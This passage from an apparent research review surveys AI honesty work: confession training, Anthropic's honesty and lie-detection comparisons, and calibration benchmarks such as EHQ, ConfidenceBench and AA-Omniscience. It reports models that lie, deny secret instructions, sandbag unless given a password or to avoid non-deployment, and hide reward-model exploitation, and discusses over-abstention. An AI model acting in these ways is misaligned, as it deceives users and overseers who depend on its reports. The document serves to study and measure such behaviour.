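OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, including cheating, inventing facts and violating instructions. On average, the chance that the model failed to comply and did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so it doesn't show how likely the model is to confess when it misbehaves. The model would have concealed or overlooked about one fault in 18 if it misbehaved in 80% of its responses, but more than one in five if it misbehaved in 20%.

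Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When no misconduct had occurred, the untrained model already reported this correctly most of the time. When misconduct had occurred, the untrained model more often said it was unsure, while the trained model more often named the instruction it had broken. The trained model appeared to do worse on one test, which checked whether the model would fail on purpose after being told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the confessions that seemed to miss the misconduct, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit.

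OpenAI reports that when the model failed to confess a fault, it almost always hadn't recognised the fault, because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training therefore offers little help at the limits of a model's knowledge. A model that is sure of a wrong birthday will sincerely report that its answer was accurate. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question it is asked in a confession and still not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a preliminary comparison, a second model that monitored for such problems often did worse with the confessions than with the original model's written reasoning, though the confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which confessions aren't designed to report.

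A commenter on the LessWrong version of the argument, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that only admissions are easy to check. If the model reports no problems, the grader has to examine the whole answer to verify this. On a task where a false report of no problems passes 95% of the time, honesty would earn more reward only if admissions passed more often than that. The commenter expects confessions to work while models are bad at predicting which false reports will pass, and to help much less with far more capable models. OpenAI's experiments can't settle this, because they tested one model at a small scale. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it.

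### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

Researchers have also tried to make the answer itself honest. Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the MASK scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, but the models still told many lies. At Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared a much wider range of methods in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used five settings in which a Claude model often says things it appears to know are false. In three of them, they or earlier researchers had trained the model to do so.

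| Setting | Model | Dishonest behaviour | After the best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet | lies when its role calls for it | near or above 80% honest |
| Harm pressure | ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gives wrong answers to users who seem to plan harm | near or above 80% honest |
| Secret instruction | specially trained | follows a coded instruction and denies it | near or above 80% honest |
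| Password | specially trained | solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | regains 58% of its full performance |
| Hidden goal | specially trained | exploits the biases of a reward model and denies it | 36% honest with fine-tuning, 10% with a prompt |

The honesty training data consists of prompts that push a model to deceive, each paired with an honest response. In one example, the system prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. The user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, and in the target response the assistant says that it does and describes them. None of the training examples came from the test settings.

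Fine-tuning the models for honesty raised their average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Also telling them in the prompt that they were in a mode where the model writes only honest text raised it to 65%. The training taught the models nothing about the test questions, so new knowledge can't explain the gain. The models also hadn't merely forgotten how to lie, because further training on code or ordinary web text had clearly less effect. Steering the models' activations towards honesty generally worked less well than these simpler methods.

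The gains vary widely around the average, and some are not clearly desirable. In the harm-pressure setting, "honest" means giving a correct answer to someone who wants to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. The researchers blocked refusal, which Claude would often have chosen, and they take no position on whether lying might then be better.

The specially trained models also may not have been lying. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie don't believe their statements are false. They surveyed seven families of openly available models and found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex.

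Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the password model. When they had it continue the conversation in the user's place, the simulated user called 77% of wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of right ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as for abstention quality J, gives a score of 0.37, so the model had some, but far from complete, information about its errors.

They also asked models to judge whether responses contained falsehoods. The untreated models separated true from false responses with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best honesty treatment raised this to 0.88. In August 2026, Anthropic published another study in which detectors fine-tuned to spot lies barely beat simple prompts on unfamiliar cases.

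### Whether the two kinds of honesty improve together

None of these studies measured a model's calibration on factual questions before and after honesty training, so they can't show whether a model that learns to report its conduct honestly also states its confidence more accurately.

Training a model to report its own errors and misconduct could also lead it to express more doubt about facts. A confession includes the model's uncertainties, and the prompt that Wang and colleagues used to generate honest training responses included an instruction to admit being unsure instead of making up information. But reporting misconduct and recognising the limits of one's knowledge draw on different information. A lie on MASK contradicts something the model demonstrably believes, whereas a wrong answer to a question beyond the model's knowledge often comes with no sign of error. OpenAI found that the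 remaining failures came mostly from mistakes the model hadn't noticed, which suggests that confession training makes a model report what it recognises but doesn't help it recognise more.

In a simple experiment, researchers could have a model answer SimpleQA questions and state its confidence, before and after confession training, and compare the AUROC. They could also test the reverse by running MASK on a model trained with RLCR, whose reward covers stated confidence but not whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

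## Tests of released models

The training experiments in the preceding sections compared copies of a model that differed mainly in the framework used to train them. Outsiders can't make that comparison for commercial models, because developers don't publish a matching copy trained without the part meant to improve honesty. Successive products also differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because of improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Even if that is right, comparing the two products can't show how much any single change contributed.

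Tests of released models can still show how often users get false answers and whether models that abstain more also state their confidence more accurately.

### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Şenol and colleagues put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026. They switched off web search and rejected any response for which the provider reported hidden reasoning. There were 750 questions of each kind:

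- Invented entities, such as people, places and scientific concepts that don't exist.
- Events that took place after the model's training data ended.
- Obscure facts that have a reliable source but rarely appear in text.
- Missing values. The model receives a short document and a question about a value that the researchers have blacked out.

A program labelled each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong one. In a separate message, the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores:

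$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,R + 0.45\,F + 0.25\,C.$$

R, for restraint, is the share of questions on which the model abstained or hedged. F is the share on which it avoided an unqualified wrong answer. C is 1 minus the ECE of its unqualified answers. The weights reflect the researchers' view that an unqualified wrong answer does the most harm.

| Model | EHQ | Abstained or hedged | Unqualified, right | Unqualified, wrong | ECE |
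|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.80 | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.79 | 82.2% | 5.2% | 12.6% | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.78 | 85.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.59 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.51 | 42.5% | 8.5% | 48.9% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% | 0.74 |
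| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 0.42 |
| Nova Pro | 0.47 | 44.3% | 7.1% | 48.6% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 55.9% | 0.46 |
| Nova Micro | 0.41 | 43.9% | 3.1% | 52.9% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.41 | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 36.7% | 9.0% | 54.4% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.70 |

The four Claude models stated far fewer outright falsehoods than the others. The cause of their caution predates the current version of Anthropic's constitution, which asks Claude to acknowledge ignorance. That version dates from January 2026, but Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, already held back as often as any newer Claude model tested. This test can't identify the cause.

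Restraint did not reliably predict calibration. The correlation across models was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had the second-lowest restraint and the second-best calibration.

GPT-5.4-mini's second-best result was still poor. Only 12% of its unqualified answers were right, and its ECE was 0.37. If it had stated 12% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero. Half of the questions ask about an invented entity or a missing value. No answer to these can be right, so on them C depends only on how little confidence a model reports in its false answers. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini's average confidence was at most about 49%. An application that asks for the model's confidence could use it as a warning, but a user who reads only the answer sees a false statement with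 no qualification.

The newer model scored higher than the older one in all four families where the researchers could compare them, by 0.05 on average. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend. The score's components also show that a model can score higher overall and still give users a worse result. Claude 5 Sonnet gave more unqualified wrong answers than Claude 4 Sonnet (16.0% against 12.6%), but scored higher mainly because its calibration was much better. GPT-5.4-mini held back only slightly more often than GPT-4o mini, and nearly all of its gain came from the confidence figures.

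Claude 5 Sonnet's first place also depends on how one averages calibration across kinds of question. The model drops to fourth if each kind counts equally, instead of in proportion to the number of unqualified answers it gave.

### Over-abstention and labelling errors

EHQ can hardly detect over-abstention because it rewards caution on questions that models are not expected to be able to answer. A program that declined 2,999 questions and answered the last one correctly with 100% confidence would score almost 1.

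Şenol and colleagues did run a control for missing values. They restored the value in 259 documents and asked the same questions again. The models answered 99.2% of these correctly and had held back on 96.6% of the versions without the value, so blanket refusal can't explain their caution on these documents. These documents may have been easier than the rest. The average EHQ for missing values was 0.679, which is possible only if the models held back on at most about 91% of all 750 questions.

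The other three kinds of question had no such control. A model that declines to describe an invented research institute may also decline to describe a real but little-known one. A model's result for documents also can't be assumed to hold for the other kinds of question. Nova Pro ranked first on missing values but tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on missing values and first on invented entities. A company whose assistant answers from supplied documents should therefore test it on documents that lack the answer.

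The automatic labels are another weakness. Two people independently labelled 560 responses and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The program's kappa against their final labels was only 0.41 for the four categories and 0.67 for the simpler choice between restraint and an unqualified answer. It often missed hedges and abstentions, so it understated restraint by 14 percentage points on average.

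The published figures imply that this error lowered the measured restraint of Claude models by about 6 percentage points and that of the other models by about 17. If the same bias affects both R and F, it would account for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap in EHQ between Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V4. The four Claude models also ranked highest with human labels, though in a different order and on only 40 responses each. Claude's lead is probably real but smaller than the table shows.

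Confidence figures given after an abstention were unusable. The prompt told models to report 0 if they had given no answer, but depending on the model, they did so in 7% to 80% of abstentions. Claude 5 Sonnet tended to report figures such as 95%, perhaps meaning that it was confident in its decision to abstain. Şenol and colleagues therefore left abstentions out of C. Researchers who compute calibration over all responses need confidence figures that refer to a guess at the answer.

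The ranking also applies only to models with reasoning switched off. The researchers had to exclude newer Gemini models, whose reasoning they couldn't switch off. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately, so the same products could rank differently in normal use.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter require spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter the recall of a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that its answer was right.

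The table shows eight of the models and a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, is the Brier score each would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
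| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

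Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, and the difference in ECE is small compared with the variation between runs. The last column is a better reason to prefer Claude's confidence figures, which improved its Brier score by 0.079 over a constant figure, compared with 0.040 for Gemini's. Gemini reached the same Brier score largely by answering more questions correctly.

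Five models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses blindly and always states 25% confidence. Blind guessers score fairly well because they are usually wrong and state low confidence, so doing worse than them is less damning than it sounds. Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored 0.244 even if it had stated its exact overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the five, but its confidence figures were clearly better than a constant one, unlike those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

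Some of the gain over a constant figure may come from recognising types of question. A model can report 25% for anything about kiosks and near certainty for arithmetic without knowing which of its answers within each type are right. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, better than the 0.157 they would have scored by reporting only their average accuracy on each type. The same comparison for the models would show how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones within each type.

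Refusals also make some models' scores hard to interpret. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which helps a model that would otherwise have given a wrong answer at 90% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions, the highest share of any model. Most refusals in the study concerned words from books and cited copyright, so they had nothing to do with uncertainty.

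ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that newer models were not always better calibrated. Their example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. The I-CALM experiments also found this model badly calibrated on factual questions. It is a small model, however, and comparing it with larger ones mixes age with size. Within each line of models, scores improved steadily. Claude Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions, Claude Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145, and Gemini Pro from 0.213 to 0.103.

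GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because users can change its reasoning effort without changing the model. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. As in the earlier experiments on reasoning length, more reasoning helped at first, then brought no clear further gain.

### Right, wrong and withheld answers on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, publishes the most extensive figures on factual errors by current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the company launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers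 once, in its own words and without tools.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining scores zero. This is the confidence-target rule with a target of 50%. The table covers both editions, but their scores are not directly comparable. The shares of wrong and withheld answers were calculated from the published scores, and "withheld" includes some partial answers.

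| Model | Edition | Net score | Right | Wrong | Withheld | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 16 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
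| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

When the test launched, even leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Later models improved partly by knowing more and partly by abstaining more often. Claude Fable 5 answered 9 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro and 18 points fewer incorrectly, so about half of the drop in wrong answers came from abstaining more often. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5 with a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, so its result may describe a combination of models. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, but it abstained so rarely that two less accurate models had better net scores.

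The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro looks most like the effect of an honesty framework. Artificial Analysis reported that the two models had nearly the same accuracy, but the newer one's net score was twice as high. If both models knew the same things, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer about 45% of the questions the older model got wrong and only 2% of those it got right, which gives a J of roughly 0.43. A reward for abstention, better reasoning or a different system prompt could each have produced this result.

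Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current edition, although it gives fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1. A larger penalty for errors would widen its lead. If the penalty were 3 instead of 1, the same responses would give Carbon a score of about 45 and Fable about 2. These figures are not enough to estimate Carbon's J.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-answer rate. It divides wrong answers by all responses that are not right:

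$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{withheld}}.$$

*AA-Omniscience* therefore gave Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 88% even though the model answered 54% of the questions correctly. A news summary, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but this is impossible because the two figures add up to more than 100%. About 40% of all responses were wrong.

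A program that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%, but it ranked far from the top for both accuracy and net score. In the current edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. It is not among the top three for net score, so at that rate it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

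The rate can get worse when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.1 gave right answers to another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because the same number of errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so the rise would roughly cancel Fable's gain from the extra right answers. The index does give credit for abstention, which Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks don't, but the net score would be a better way to do it.

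### Developers' own figures

System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, sometimes divide factual responses into right, wrong and unsure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience. On ECLeKTic, a multilingual question set based on Wikipedia articles that each existed in only one language, it was unsure about 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong. That leaves about 33% right, so when it did give an answer, it was wrong 27% of the time.

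A count of unsure responses can't show that this result is "well-calibrated rather than overconfident", as the summary describes it, because the count doesn't include the model's stated confidence. The high share of abstentions does explain why the model had the fewest wrong answers of the models compared.

The same summary reports a separate test with false premises, in which Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic made this test harder than earlier versions, so these percentages can't be compared with those in its earlier cards. OpenAI similarly warns in the Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the ones it published at launch. It is therefore safer to compare models from the same developer using figures from a single card.
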